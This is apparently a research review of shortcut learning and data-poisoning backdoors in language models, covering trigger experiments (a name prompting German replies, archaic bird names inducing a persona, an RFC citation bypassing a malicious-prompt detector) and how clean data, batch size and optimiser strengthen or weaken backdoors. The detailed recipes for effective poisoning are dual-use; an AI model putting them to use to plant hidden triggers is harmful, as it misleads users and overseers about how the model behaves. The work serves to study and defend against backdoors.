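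Deeper networks also had a larger bias when the ratio was 64 and the shortcut was 85% reliable. Hermann and colleagues compared ReLU networks with linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between layers, and with tanh networks, which use a smooth S-shaped one. Both nonlinear types had a larger bias than the linear networks, and one nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it.

In another version, Hermann and colleagues made the core feature less available by passing it through several layers of a random network before adding it to the input, so that recovering it required undoing a more complicated transformation. The trained networks again over-relied on the shortcut, which was easier to recover.

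They also turned the two features into images of a circle and a square, whose colours depended on the hidden numbers. The circle served as the shortcut. When the circle was larger, ResNet-18, a common image classifier, relied on it more than the optimal classifier did. At an availability ratio of four, this happened even when the circle was less reliable than the square.

### Birds and backgrounds

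Each photograph in the Waterbirds dataset combines a picture of a bird with a background of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so the background is a possible shortcut. Hermann and colleagues kept the bird's reliability as a predictor of the label at 99% and varied the background's. They then tested ResNet-18 on photographs where bird and background agreed and on others where the two conflicted.

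As the background became more reliable, accuracy rose on photographs where the bird and background agreed and fell where they conflicted. The networks' response to the background therefore increased with its reliability, but much more steeply than the optimal classifier's. The optimal response is small because the bird is stronger evidence. If the bird is 99% reliable, the background is 95% reliable and the two err independently, the bird contributes ln 99, or about 4.6, to the log odds, and the background contributes only ln 19, or about 2.9. A classifier that combines them correctly should follow the bird whenever they conflict.

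Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained networks to predict whether a face was labelled "Attractive" and varied how well smiling predicted that label.

This comparison puts the networks at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the optimal classifier is given the kind of bird and background in each photograph, whereas ResNet-18 started from random weights and had to learn to recognise them from at most 1,200 photographs. A network that recognises birds poorly can predict the label more accurately by using the background, so more training photographs might have narrowed the gap.

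Further tests changed the photographs while keeping the background's reliability the same. Making the birds larger, removing patches of the background or turning it grey all improved accuracy on photographs where the bird and background conflicted. The background's availability therefore affected the networks' decisions separately from its reliability. Similar effects appeared in a larger network that had already learned general image features from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Only this network's final layer was trained for the task.

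### A sign rule for availability

Hermann and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel to explain the difference between linear and nonlinear networks. A very wide network behaves approximately like a simpler method that predicts a new input's label from its similarity to each training example. The kernel is the formula for that similarity. In a linear network it is the dot product of the two inputs, while in a ReLU network it also depends nonlinearly on the angle between them.

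Their analysis measures how much the trained network's output would change after a small rescaling of each feature. In a two-layer linear network, the output is equally sensitive to both features, whatever their availabilities. In a two-layer ReLU network, the sensitivities can differ, and the direction of the bias is

sign[(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)·(a₁ − a₂)]

where a₁ and a₂ are the features' availabilities. A result of +1 is a bias towards the more available feature, and −1 is a bias towards the less available one. The rule amounts to multiplying each feature's availability by its μ and picking the feature with the larger product. If two features are equally reliable, the more available one always wins. A less reliable shortcut needs an advantage in availability, which we can calculate for a core feature with 90% reliability.

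| Shortcut's reliability | μ_s | Availability ratio above which the shortcut wins |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.28 | 1.0 |
| 85% | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 1.9 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 5.1 |

These thresholds are rough. The proof approximates the ReLU kernel with a simpler function and assumes that examples with the same label are very close together. In the experiments, they are spread widely enough that the core feature is wrong 10% of the time. The rule also predicts only the direction of the bias, because the sensitivities first differ in their ninth derivatives, and that difference doesn't directly show how large the bias will be in a trained network.

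The ridge penalty explains why the linear result seems to conflict with the ridge model of Clarke and colleagues, which is also linear but gives more credit to the more available feature. Without a penalty, doubling the size of a feature halves its coefficient and leaves the predictions unchanged.

Lim and colleagues, whose 2026 analysis also uses the neural tangent kernel, call the assumption of tightly grouped examples "somewhat risky". In their analysis, the training data forms clusters, and the biggest clusters consist of examples that share a shortcut. For clusters in perpendicular directions, the size of the weight that a linear network gives to cluster k's direction is

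w_k = π_k·m_k/(V + π_k·m_k²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, m_k is its distance from the origin, and V is the average variance within clusters. If V is zero, the weight is 1/m_k, and the cluster's share makes no difference. If V is 0.5 and both clusters are at a distance of 1, a cluster with 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.64 and one with 10% gets 0.17. So even a linear network can favour a feature simply because more examples have it. In this formula V acts like a ridge penalty, although it comes from variation in the data.

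### Evidence and extractability in language models

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, studied the same competition in language. They started from a known failure of BERT, an early language model that researchers often fine-tuned as a classifier. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words. In the training data, 90% of pairs with this kind of overlap had the label "entailment". Yet other researchers could recover who did what to whom from BERT's internal representations with over 90% accuracy, so a better feature seemed to be available.

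Lovering and colleagues suggested that the outcome depends on how extractable the better feature is compared with the shortcut, and on how much of the training data contradicts the shortcut. In their design, which Cruz and colleagues later borrowed for reinforcement learning, a share p of the training examples has the spurious feature without the target feature. Here these examples have the negative label, and the spurious feature's ΔP is again (1 − p)/(1 + p).

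In the first test, a small network classified sequences of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target feature was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, a p of 0.1% was enough to eliminate errors, even though it lowered the spurious feature's ΔP only from 1 to 0.998. When the target feature was that the first and last numbers match, which is much harder to detect, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut. At the highest share tested, 50%, ΔP was 0.33.

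ΔP therefore did not determine how much the network used the shortcut, and neither did the shortcut's predictive value among otherwise similar examples. For any p above zero, examples without the target feature always have the negative label, whether or not they contain a 2. The network still used the 2 when the target feature was hard to extract.

Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned the pre-trained language models BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2 to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They made 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the target feature was subject-verb agreement and the spurious feature was an opening word such as "often". For each pair, they found the smallest p at which the model classified the test sentences almost perfectly. The easier the target feature was to extract relative to the spurious one, the less contrary evidence the model needed. The rank correlation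 between relative extractability and the smallest p was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target feature was easier to extract than the spurious one, models tended to use it even if the two always occurred together.

The evidence is stronger for p than for extractability. Lovering and colleagues set p themselves, so they can attribute the fall in errors to it. They measured extractability but did not vary it within a task, and they caution that its relationship with feature use may not be causal. Pairs of features that differ in extractability could also differ in other ways. Hermann and colleagues varied both factors independently, but in small networks and image classifiers.

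### The same test with reinforcement learning

Cruz and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-2, rewarding it for writing positive or negative text. When the target and spurious features always occurred together in training, the model earned higher rewards on test prompts that had one feature without the other in tasks where the target feature was easier to extract.

As the share of contrary evidence increased, the models generally learned to ignore the spurious feature when it appeared alone. The share needed for high rewards on such prompts was 1% for the film_vs_movie task (ΔP = 0.98), 5% for score (ΔP = 0.90) and 50% for whitespace_count (ΔP = 0.33). The tasks that needed more contrary evidence had less extractable target features.

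The model sometimes learned to ignore the spurious feature without learning the right rule. On prompts with only the target feature, which never appeared in training, more evidence improved results in the score task but not in most of the others. In whitespace_count, a high p even lowered the reward on prompts with both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt, because the target feature had become rare and was hard to detect. This would have looked like success if the model had been tested only on prompts with the spurious feature and not the target feature.

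The researchers excluded training runs that did not earn high rewards on prompts with neither feature, so the results cover only runs that learned at least part of the task.

### What the model learned beforehand

Several experiments varied the pre-training that makes some features more available than others. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on data that fitted a grammatical rule and a superficial one equally well. The paper distinguishes between a model's ability to extract a grammatical feature and its tendency to use that feature in new cases. It concludes that models can acquire this tendency from pre-training, but only with a large amount of data.

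In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) varied both pre-training and the reliability of a shortcut. They pre-trained small language models to count how often a given letter appears in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. The letter b appeared exactly once more than a in 0%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the fine-tuning strings, depending on the experiment. A model that was already good at counting a could get these strings right by counting a and adding one.

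The result depended on how many of the pre-training counting tasks had required counting b. When only 0.1% had, the fine-tuned models generally did well only on test strings with the pattern. They learned to count b itself only if some fine-tuning strings lacked the pattern and the learning rate was high enough. When 10% or 30% of the pre-training tasks had required counting b, models learned to count it even if most, but not all, of the fine-tuning strings had the pattern.

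Lim and colleagues found something similar in images. They trained ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats on photographs in which 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. The network relied on colour when it started from random weights, but relied more on the animal itself when it had already trained on ImageNet, which includes many dogs and cats.

Language models also have such preferences when they learn from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave two versions of GPT-3 sixteen labelled examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. For instance, if all the positive examples were favourable film reviews and all the negative ones unfavourable restaurant reviews, the label could depend on either sentiment or topic. Both versions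 generally relied on sentiment. When the task was to compare two pieces of text, the original version tended to rely on superficial features such as shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions relied on meaning.

Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the other feature. On average, the instruction-trained version followed that feature in 30.5% of cases where the two conflicted. Including examples that fitted only that feature raised the figure by 21 percentage points, to about half. Explaining the rule in each example raised it by 34 points. Examples that should have settled which feature mattered therefore had a limited effect on a strong existing preference.

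### Does reliability affect availability?

Hermann and colleagues could set reliability and availability separately only because they constructed the data. Lim and colleagues proposed a way to measure availability in ordinary datasets. They use the neural tangent kernel to identify the patterns of labels that a network learns fastest. A feature scores high on their measure when the labels it predicts match those patterns.

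In a set of handwritten digits with a small patch in the corner of some images, enlarging the patch made it more available by this measure, as expected. But a shortcut's measured availability also rose when Lim and colleagues strengthened its correlation with the correct label, possibly because the images then fall more neatly into groups that share the shortcut. If the same happens in language models, making a trigger more reliable could increase its influence both by giving the model better evidence that the trigger predicts the behaviour and by making the trigger easier to learn.

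This evidence is still preliminary. For the photographs, Lim and colleagues chose their shortcut labels by looking at the trained network's predictions, so it is unsurprising that the predictions matched those labels better than they matched the correct ones. The difference was still small, at about 83% against 82% on Waterbirds. Lim and colleagues also report that the measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

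### Triggers that work only part of the time

Suppose 70% of the training prompts that open with "Michael" get a German reply and all other prompts get an English one, so ΔP for the name is 0.7. The most direct test of whether a language model weights a trigger by its predictive value would be to measure how often the fine-tuned model replies in German to prompts that open with "Michael". A brief search for such experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none, but it was not thorough enough to rule them out.

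Backdoor studies usually make the trigger perfectly reliable. Khilar, for example, describes a working backdoor as one whose attack success rate is close to 100%. This matches the training rate, but a model that exaggerated any pattern above some reliability threshold would produce the same result.

Theory gives different predictions for a partly reliable trigger, depending on how developers train and use the model. Under log loss, a model that gives German a probability of p for Michael has an average loss of

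−0.7·ln p − 0.3·ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when p is 0.7. A model that fits the data well and samples its replies from its own probabilities should therefore match the training rate. But developers often lower a setting called the temperature, which makes likely words more likely. If the first word determines the language, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds of German, from 7/3 to 49/9, and raises the rate to 84%. At a temperature of zero, the model always outputs the most likely word, so every reply to Michael would be in German.

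Reinforcement learning could produce the same exaggeration in the model itself. Suppose a German reply earns the reward for a random 70% of Michael's prompts and an English reply earns it for the other 30%. A model that always answers him in German earns the reward 70% of the time, while a model that answers in German for a random 70% of his prompts earns it 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Training therefore favours always answering him in German.

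Other effects could push the rate below 70%. Penalising changes to the weights or stopping training early would keep the model closer to the original, which replies in English. Repeated training on the same examples could let the model memorise which of Michael's prompts had German replies, and the training data would then do little to determine how it answers new ones.

A related result suggests that the response need not be proportional. Clarke and colleagues describe an experiment on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data that does not visibly contain it. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that the trait almost disappeared from the student when a quarter of the data came from a teacher without the trait. However, the experiment had no trigger, and hidden traits may behave differently from traits that appear in the training replies.

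The shortcut experiments can't settle the question either. They record which label a classifier chooses, and a classifier that assigns one label a 70% probability will choose it every time. The language models fine-tuned in them are also very small by current standards, and larger models may extract features that were difficult for BERT or GPT-2.

A direct test would fine-tune copies of a current model with triggers that are, say, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% reliable. Each copy should train on the same number of triggered prompts, to keep the amount of evidence constant, along with contrastive clean data. The experimenter would then sample replies at a temperature of 1. Language is a convenient behaviour to test because a reply is usually in either German or English. Misaligned advice can also vary in severity, so a less reliable trigger might produce milder advice rather than fewer bad replies,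 and the experimenter would need to measure both how often bad advice appears and how severe it is.

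## Backdoor experiments that change the clean data around fixed poisoned examples

In a backdoor experiment, researchers can keep a trigger perfectly reliable and vary only the examples that do not contain it. Clarke and colleagues found that a set of poisoned examples that had no visible effect by itself produced a strong backdoor once the training data also contained clean examples of the same task. They call this homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscientific belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger. Earlier studies had variously found that clean data makes little difference to a backdoor, weakens it, or restricts it to its trigger. Differences in experimental design can probably explain most of the disagreement.

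### German answers from lists of numbers

The main experiment, with the number lists for Michael and Alice, relies on subliminal learning, in which a trait transfers through data that does not visibly contain it. This works only if the student and teacher start from the same model.

The German-speaking teacher was Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about eight billion parameters. The same model without the German instruction wrote the clean lists, half for prompts with one of ten other names and half for prompts with no name. A filter kept only lists of five to ten whole numbers and discarded any that included numbers with strong cultural associations, such as 404 and 911. The student, also Qwen3-8B, trained on these lists with LoRA, a method that keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

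Each student then answered ten conversational questions, five times each, with the name Michael, with two names from the clean data, with two names that were new to it, and with no name. A student trained for ten passes on only 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. As Clarke and colleagues added clean lists to the same 5,000, German answers to Michael became more frequent, reaching 72.0% with 100,000 clean lists. The rate on control prompts stayed at 0%. Gemma-3-4b-it, about half the size, went from 0% to 98.7% with 15,000 poisoned lists.

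Longer training alone did not cause the rise. Adding 100,000 clean lists makes training about twenty times as long, but three students trained on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for 8,210 steps, as many as the largest mixture takes, never answered in German either. Adding more poisoned lists without clean ones had little effect. With 100,000 poisoned lists, at most 4.0% of answers to Michael were in German at any point in training, and German was about as common for the two unfamiliar names. Students also learned the behaviour without repeated lists. Those that saw each of 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean lists only once answered Michael in German 84.0% of the time.

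Fixing the total number of examples also keeps training length the same across mixtures. With 30,000 lists in total, the German rate was 0% with no poison, 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and 0% when all of them were. In a second set of runs, with newly generated lists and a slightly different training setting, the rate peaked at 46.0%, when 35% of the lists were poisoned. In the same set, teachers that answered in French and Spanish gave peaks of 32.7% and 27.3%, respectively. The rise and fall is therefore more certain than the height or position of the peak.

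### Bird names and handwritten digits

The effect also appears outside subliminal learning. In another experiment, Michael asks for a bird species in the poisoned prompts, and the replies are 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer used. In the clean prompts, James or Alice makes the same request, and the replies are names from the same book that are still used, such as "Sharp-shinned Hawk". Betley and colleagues (2025) had already found that training on the archaic names made GPT-4.1 answer unrelated questions like someone from the nineteenth century.

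Clarke and colleagues looked for this persona in answers to general questions, such as ones about sources of energy. With 600 poisoned examples alone, at most 10.0% of answers to Michael showed it. With 20,000 clean examples added, the rate rose to 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for Gemma-3-4b-it, while the average for the other two names stayed at or below 6.1%. In a control with the same total number of examples and training steps but only 100 poisoned examples, Gemma's rate was 7.7%, so clean data and long training are not enough without sufficient poisoned examples.

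These rates probably overstate how often the models adopted a full persona, because the language model that judged the answers was lenient. A rater checked 220 of its positive verdicts by hand and found a coherent persona in 55.5% of the answers. Much of the rest contained only archaic or historical fragments. A stricter second rater accepted 27.5% of a subsample of 40. However, the fragments appeared only in answers to Michael, so they are still good evidence that the name made a difference.

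In the third experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. They then fine-tuned it on 500 poisoned images, which were digits from 0 to 4 with a white square in the bottom right corner and the label 7. Every training set also included 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the square. The square therefore had a ΔP of 1 for the label 7 from the start, and so did being a digit from 0 to 4, because no such digit appeared without the square.

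When the square was added to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of digits from 0 to 4 without the square to the training data raised this to 60.5%, while the network classified at most 0.3% of test images without the square as 7. When the 9,000 added images were instead of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which do not help separate the square from the kind of digit, the rate was 6.2%. All runs took the same number of training steps, so the network trained on each poisoned image about 38 times without the added images and only about 8 times with them.

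In this experiment, the network trained without clean data classified 83.5% of digits from 0 to 4 as 7s even when they had no square, so it had learned to associate the label with the kind of digit.

When digits from 0 to 4 had the square, the network almost always answered 7, with or without clean data. Anyone who tested only those images would have concluded that clean data made no difference to the backdoor.

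### Which clean data works

In a further test, Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers. The German rate was 0%, even with 40,000 Alpaca examples alongside 10,000 poisoned lists. The name has a ΔP of 1 over this whole dataset, but it is confounded with the number task because every number list contains it. The student's behaviour was not consistent with ΔP over the whole dataset. It was consistent with the name's predictive value among similar examples, which is undefined here because there are no number lists without the name.

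Replacing half of 20,000 clean lists with Alpaca examples weakened the backdoor without removing it. The German rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% when the original model had written the Alpaca answers, and to 10.4% when the answers came from the dataset itself. The student's training data linked German to the name equally strongly in both cases, so unrelated data may do more than replace clean lists.

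The bird experiment compared clean data at a finer scale. The first three rows of this table come from training sets with 200 poisoned and 4,800 clean examples, and the last row combines training sets of several other sizes.

| Clean replies | Persona rate, Qwen3-8B | Persona rate, Gemma-3-4b-it |
|---|---|---|
| Modern names for the same birds | 60.1% | 74.3% |
| Other modern bird names | 41.0% | 45.7% |
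| Names from Audubon's book still in use | 39.8% | 32.0% |
| Answers to general instructions | at most 0.5% | at most 0.5% |

The most effective replies named the same birds as the poisoned replies, so the two sets differed mainly in how old the names were. After Clarke and colleagues corrected five wrong pairs in that list, the rate for Qwen3-8B was 77.5%.

The source of the clean replies can also matter. In a variant of the number-list experiment, the teacher was a model that Clarke and colleagues had trained to be misaligned only when the user was Michael. With 300,000 lists in total, the student's misalignment rate for Michael peaked at 74.6% when this teacher also wrote the clean lists, but at 33.6% when the original model wrote them. This may be because lists from the same author differ in fewer ways besides the name. The source is not always so important. In the German experiment,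 Gemma still reached rates of 38% to 46% when the clean replies were random numbers, compared with at least 88% for lists from the original model. Qwen3-8B showed no consistent rise with random numbers.

The German answers required the trigger. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every example, poisoned and clean, the German rate was 0% in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had exceeded 90% with the names.

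In one experiment, a single student trained on lists from five teachers, along with shared clean lists. Each teacher had its own language and its own name for the user. When the names suited the languages, such as Pierre for French and Dmitri for Russian, the student answered each name in the matching language, although the Swahili answers were repetitive. With common American names such as Kevin and Nancy, it learned only German and French. The names predicted the languages equally well in both versions, so what the model already associated with the names probably mattered too.

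### How many poisoned examples it takes

Clean data did not make up for a shortage of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B answered Michael in German 0% of the time after training on 400 poisoned lists, 18.0% after 500, 32.7% after 650 and 70.0% after 1,500. Gemma needed more poisoned lists, and in a training set of 30,000 lists, its best rate in each run averaged 0% with 750 poisoned lists, 4.7% with 1,500 and 42.7% with 3,000. The name was a perfect predictor in every case, and only the amount of evidence changed.

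The minimum also seems to depend on how the poison is spread through training. A model updates its weights after each batch of examples. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, one list in 201 was poisoned, so the usual batch of 128 lists contained fewer than one poisoned list on average. None of the nine runs with batches of 16, 32 or 64 lists produced any German, although they made more updates than runs with larger batches. One of three runs with batches of 128 reached 30%, and two of three with batches of 256 reached 24%.

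More clean data can therefore weaken a backdoor when there are few poisoned examples. With 500 poisoned lists and a batch size of 128, two runs reached 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but only 0% and 2% with 200,000. The number of poisoned lists per batch probably does not fully explain this drop. With 1,500 poisoned lists and 400,000 clean lists, the best rates were still between 42% and 62%, even though a batch contained only 0.48 poisoned lists on average.

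### What the ridge model does not explain

The ridge model of how credit is divided between task and trigger correctly predicts that unrelated data won't help, and that the effect needs a minimum amount of poison and peaks at an intermediate mixture. But it also predicts that poison alone has little effect in any amount, which was not true for Gemma. With no clean lists, the German rate at the end of training was 0% for 15,000 poisoned lists, between 54% and 84% for 100,000, and 100% for 200,000. Control prompts never got a German answer.

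We could try to fix the model by making *a*, the penalty on crediting the task, larger relative to *c*, the penalty on crediting the trigger. Poisoned examples alone could then install the backdoor, but adding clean data would have less effect. That would be hard to reconcile with the Gemma result, where adding clean data to 15,000 poisoned lists raised the rate from 0% to 98.7%.

Poison was also more effective when the teacher wrote its lists for prompts without a name and Clarke and colleagues added "Michael" to the prompts afterwards. With 30,000 such lists and no clean data, Qwen3-8B answered Michael in German between 28% and 70% of the time. The ridge model cannot represent this difference because the training examples still have the same two features, task and name.

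In the experiment with the misaligned teacher, the misalignment rate was 70% with 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists, but only 26% with 150,000 of each. This result doesn't fit the ridge model, in which more data of both kinds should always increase the trigger's share of the credit.

The peak in the bird experiment is another poor fit. With 5,000 examples in total, Gemma showed the persona most often when 8% or 15% were poisoned. If *a* is negligible, the formula for the best mixture puts the peak there only if q, the match between clean and poisoned tasks, is between about 0.008 and 0.03, which is implausibly low for clean prompts that ask for a bird in the same words.

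The ridge model also leaves out the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes. Most of the experiments used AdamW, which divides each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients, so even a weight with small gradients can change substantially. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which lacks this scaling, Gemma never answered in German at any of three learning rates, whereas with AdamW it did so at least 88% of the time. In the bird experiment, the model trained with SGD showed the persona in 8.8% of answers to Michael and 10.1% of answers to control prompts, so it learned a little of the persona but did not tie it to the name.

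A speculative explanation is that a name produces smaller gradients than the task, and AdamW partly evens out the difference. Clarke and colleagues also caution that the SGD runs may have trained too little.

### How far the results extend

The language-model results come from two small models and data that Clarke and colleagues constructed. They used LoRA in almost every run. With full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, Gemma also learned to answer Michael in German, but the behaviour later disappeared in six of nine runs. The experiments don't cover pre-training or full fine-tuning of larger models.

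Clarke and colleagues checked their descriptions of the experiments by reproducing all the results from scratch with help from Claude, Anthropic's language model. This is useful evidence that the descriptions are complete, but it is weaker than an independent replication because the same team ran the reproduction and Claude had access to the original results.

Most of the experiments also use a single trigger, the name Michael, and the control names do not resemble it, so it is unclear whether "Mike" or "Michelle" would also get a German answer. Lelle (2026) found in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* that a backdoor can also respond to text that resembles its trigger. Lelle trained a small model to detect malicious prompts, with a backdoor that made it label them harmless if they began with a citation of RFC 8472, an internet standard. The backdoor worked 96% of the time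 with citations of any RFC, but only 17% of the time with similar citations from other bodies. If no clean example cited a different RFC, then "RFC 8472" and "any RFC" were equally predictive, so the training data did not favour the narrower rule.

### Why other experiments found that clean data made no difference

The best-known result on clean data appears to conflict with all this. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. With 250 such documents in the training data, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up 0.00016%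 of the largest model's training text. One hundred poisoned documents were too few to teach the behaviour to models of any size.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase was present. The backdoor's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, both with 1,000 clean examples and with 100,000. In another experiment, they used 50 to 90 poisoned examples to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after the trigger. It did so in over 80% of cases, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

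The designs differ in how much contrastive clean data they include. In the Llama experiment, every dataset contained equal numbers of harmful requests with and without the trigger, and a refusal followed each request without it. Souly and colleagues varied only the number of harmless instructions. If these instructions count as unrelated data, the ridge model predicts that their number makes no difference.

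In the German experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, all the clean examples were questions of the same kind as the poisoned ones, but even the smallest dataset had plenty of clean examples. If 90 examples are poisoned and the clean questions match them perfectly, raising the number of clean questions from 910 to 99,910 reduces V, the uncertainty about the trigger's effect in the ridge model, by only 9%. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the small number of poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues saw the largest gains when they added the first contrastive examples to a large set of poisoned ones.

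One result is harder to explain this way. When Souly and colleagues resumed the pre-training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, it learned to switch to German after the trigger from just four batches made up entirely of poisoned documents. However, each of these documents contained a German passage of 300 tokens (words or parts of words) after the trigger, with ordinary English elsewhere. Pre-training teaches a model to predict every token, so most poisoned documents probably taught it both to continue in English without the trigger and to switch to German after it. The number-list students, by contrast, trained only on the replies. This is an inference from the two designs, and Souly and colleagues don't propose it.

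The results also depend on the test prompts. Souly and colleagues tested their models on the same kind of text or request that had carried the trigger in training, such as new harmful requests. On such prompts, a model can show the behaviour if it has linked that behaviour to either the task or the trigger. Clarke and colleagues mostly tested the trigger on a different task, where a model shows the behaviour only if it has linked it to the trigger. Their classifier gave both results, as the amount of clean data barely changed the square's effect on digits from 0 to 4 but greatly changed its effect on the other digits.

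Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by repeating the Llama experiment with a fixed set of poisoned examples while increasing the number of refusals from zero. Measuring the backdoor on both harmful requests and an unrelated task would show whether clean data strengthens the trigger's effect only on new tasks.

Both studies suggest that how poisoned examples are spread through training matters, but in different ways. In the number-list experiment, 500 poisoned lists had no effect when batches were small enough to contain very few of them. Souly and colleagues found that Pythia needed more poisoned documents in total when each batch contained more of them. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and concentrating the documents in fewer batches provides fewer of these updates.

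### What happens when clean data comes later

Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, clean data that comes after all the poison should leave the trigger's strength unchanged. Souly and colleagues tested this order by training Llama on harmful requests with and without the trigger, then on harmless instructions. After 100,000 harmless examples, the attack success rate had fallen almost to zero. Pythia's backdoor also faded, but more slowly, when pre-training continued on clean text.

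The model therefore loses the association without training on any example where the trigger appears without the behaviour, which contradicts the rule. This is probably because a network uses the same weights for many inputs, so training on other text can overwrite what it learned about the trigger. Mixing clean and poisoned examples partly prevents this, because the poisoned examples keep restoring the association.

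The order of the training data had a further effect that Souly and colleagues could not explain. Twenty poisoned examples produced a partly lasting backdoor when they came before the harmless instructions, but none when they came after. The researchers suggest that training on harmless data somehow makes the behaviour harder to learn.

### When clean data weakens or narrows a backdoor

Schrodi and colleagues almost eliminated a trait by making a quarter of the data clean. Their experiment had no trigger, so the student had no feature that distinguished the two teachers' examples. The clean examples therefore contradicted the poisoned ones instead of showing which feature predicted the trait. Similarly, the number-list mixtures lost their effect when Clarke and colleagues removed the names.

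Rando and Tramèr (2023) used a trigger in preference data for reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to Clarke and colleagues, the trigger failed to produce a universal backdoor when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. If the dataset's size was constant, a lower percentage also meant fewer poisoned examples, so the result might reflect a minimum number rather than a minimum share. Preference data also affects the language model less directly than example replies do. It trains a reward model to score replies, and those scores then train the language model, so a weak association could be lost between the two stages.

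In other cases, clean data mainly stops a behaviour from appearing without its trigger. Betley and colleagues trained a model on 90 poisoned examples to adopt a persona, and the persona also appeared on prompts without the trigger. When they added 3,000 benign examples, the persona appeared only with the trigger. In the digit experiment, clean data had the same effect on digits from 0 to 4.

Whether clean data creates a backdoor or narrows one therefore depends partly on how widely the model shows the behaviour when trained on the poisoned examples alone. If the model shows it everywhere, as with Betley and colleagues' persona, clean data can only confine it to prompts with the trigger. If the model ties it to a task that the test prompts lack, the behaviour first appears in tests when clean data leads the model to associate it with the trigger instead. Clarke and colleagues could switch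 between the two outcomes in their classifier. When they left out the correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified most test digits as 7s even without the square, and adding clean digits from 0 to 4 then removed the behaviour from images without the square.

Some researchers use clean examples to narrow the trigger. Yang and colleagues (2021) and Huang and colleagues (2024) included negative examples that contained only part of a trigger, so that only the full trigger would activate the backdoor. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained test models with similar examples. One model was meant to slant its answers only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Clean examples that meet only one condition lower that condition's predictive value,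 while the combination still predicts the slant perfectly. If the clean data contained neither condition, ΔP would stay at 1 for each, and the data would contain no evidence that both were required.

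## Experiments in which a system prompt or topic becomes the trigger

The name Michael had nothing to do with German until researchers paired the two. In ordinary training data, the feature that separates bad examples from good ones is more likely to be a topic, format or instruction that the model already associates with other things. Such features can also become triggers, and how strongly they do so depends on the contrast in the data and on those earlier associations.

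### Emergent misalignment

Most of these experiments measure emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks where every reply contained insecure code and no warning about it. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers often test for this with eight open-ended questions from that work, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and use another language model to judge the answers.

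Dubiński and colleagues recount that in the original experiment, GPT-4o's misalignment rate rose from 20% to 65% when prompts resembled the coding tasks it was trained on. They suggest that training shifts the model's behaviour everywhere and also teaches it behaviour specific to contexts like those in the training data. They then tested whether clean data removes both effects or only the first.

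### Poisonous fish recipes

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the recipes in which only fish and seafood dishes are poisonous, then asked the eight questions in a generic version and a sea-themed one. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of the time to one planning a seafood dinner party with historical figures. The rate for the matching generic questions was 0%. The fine-tuned GPT-4o did as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy.

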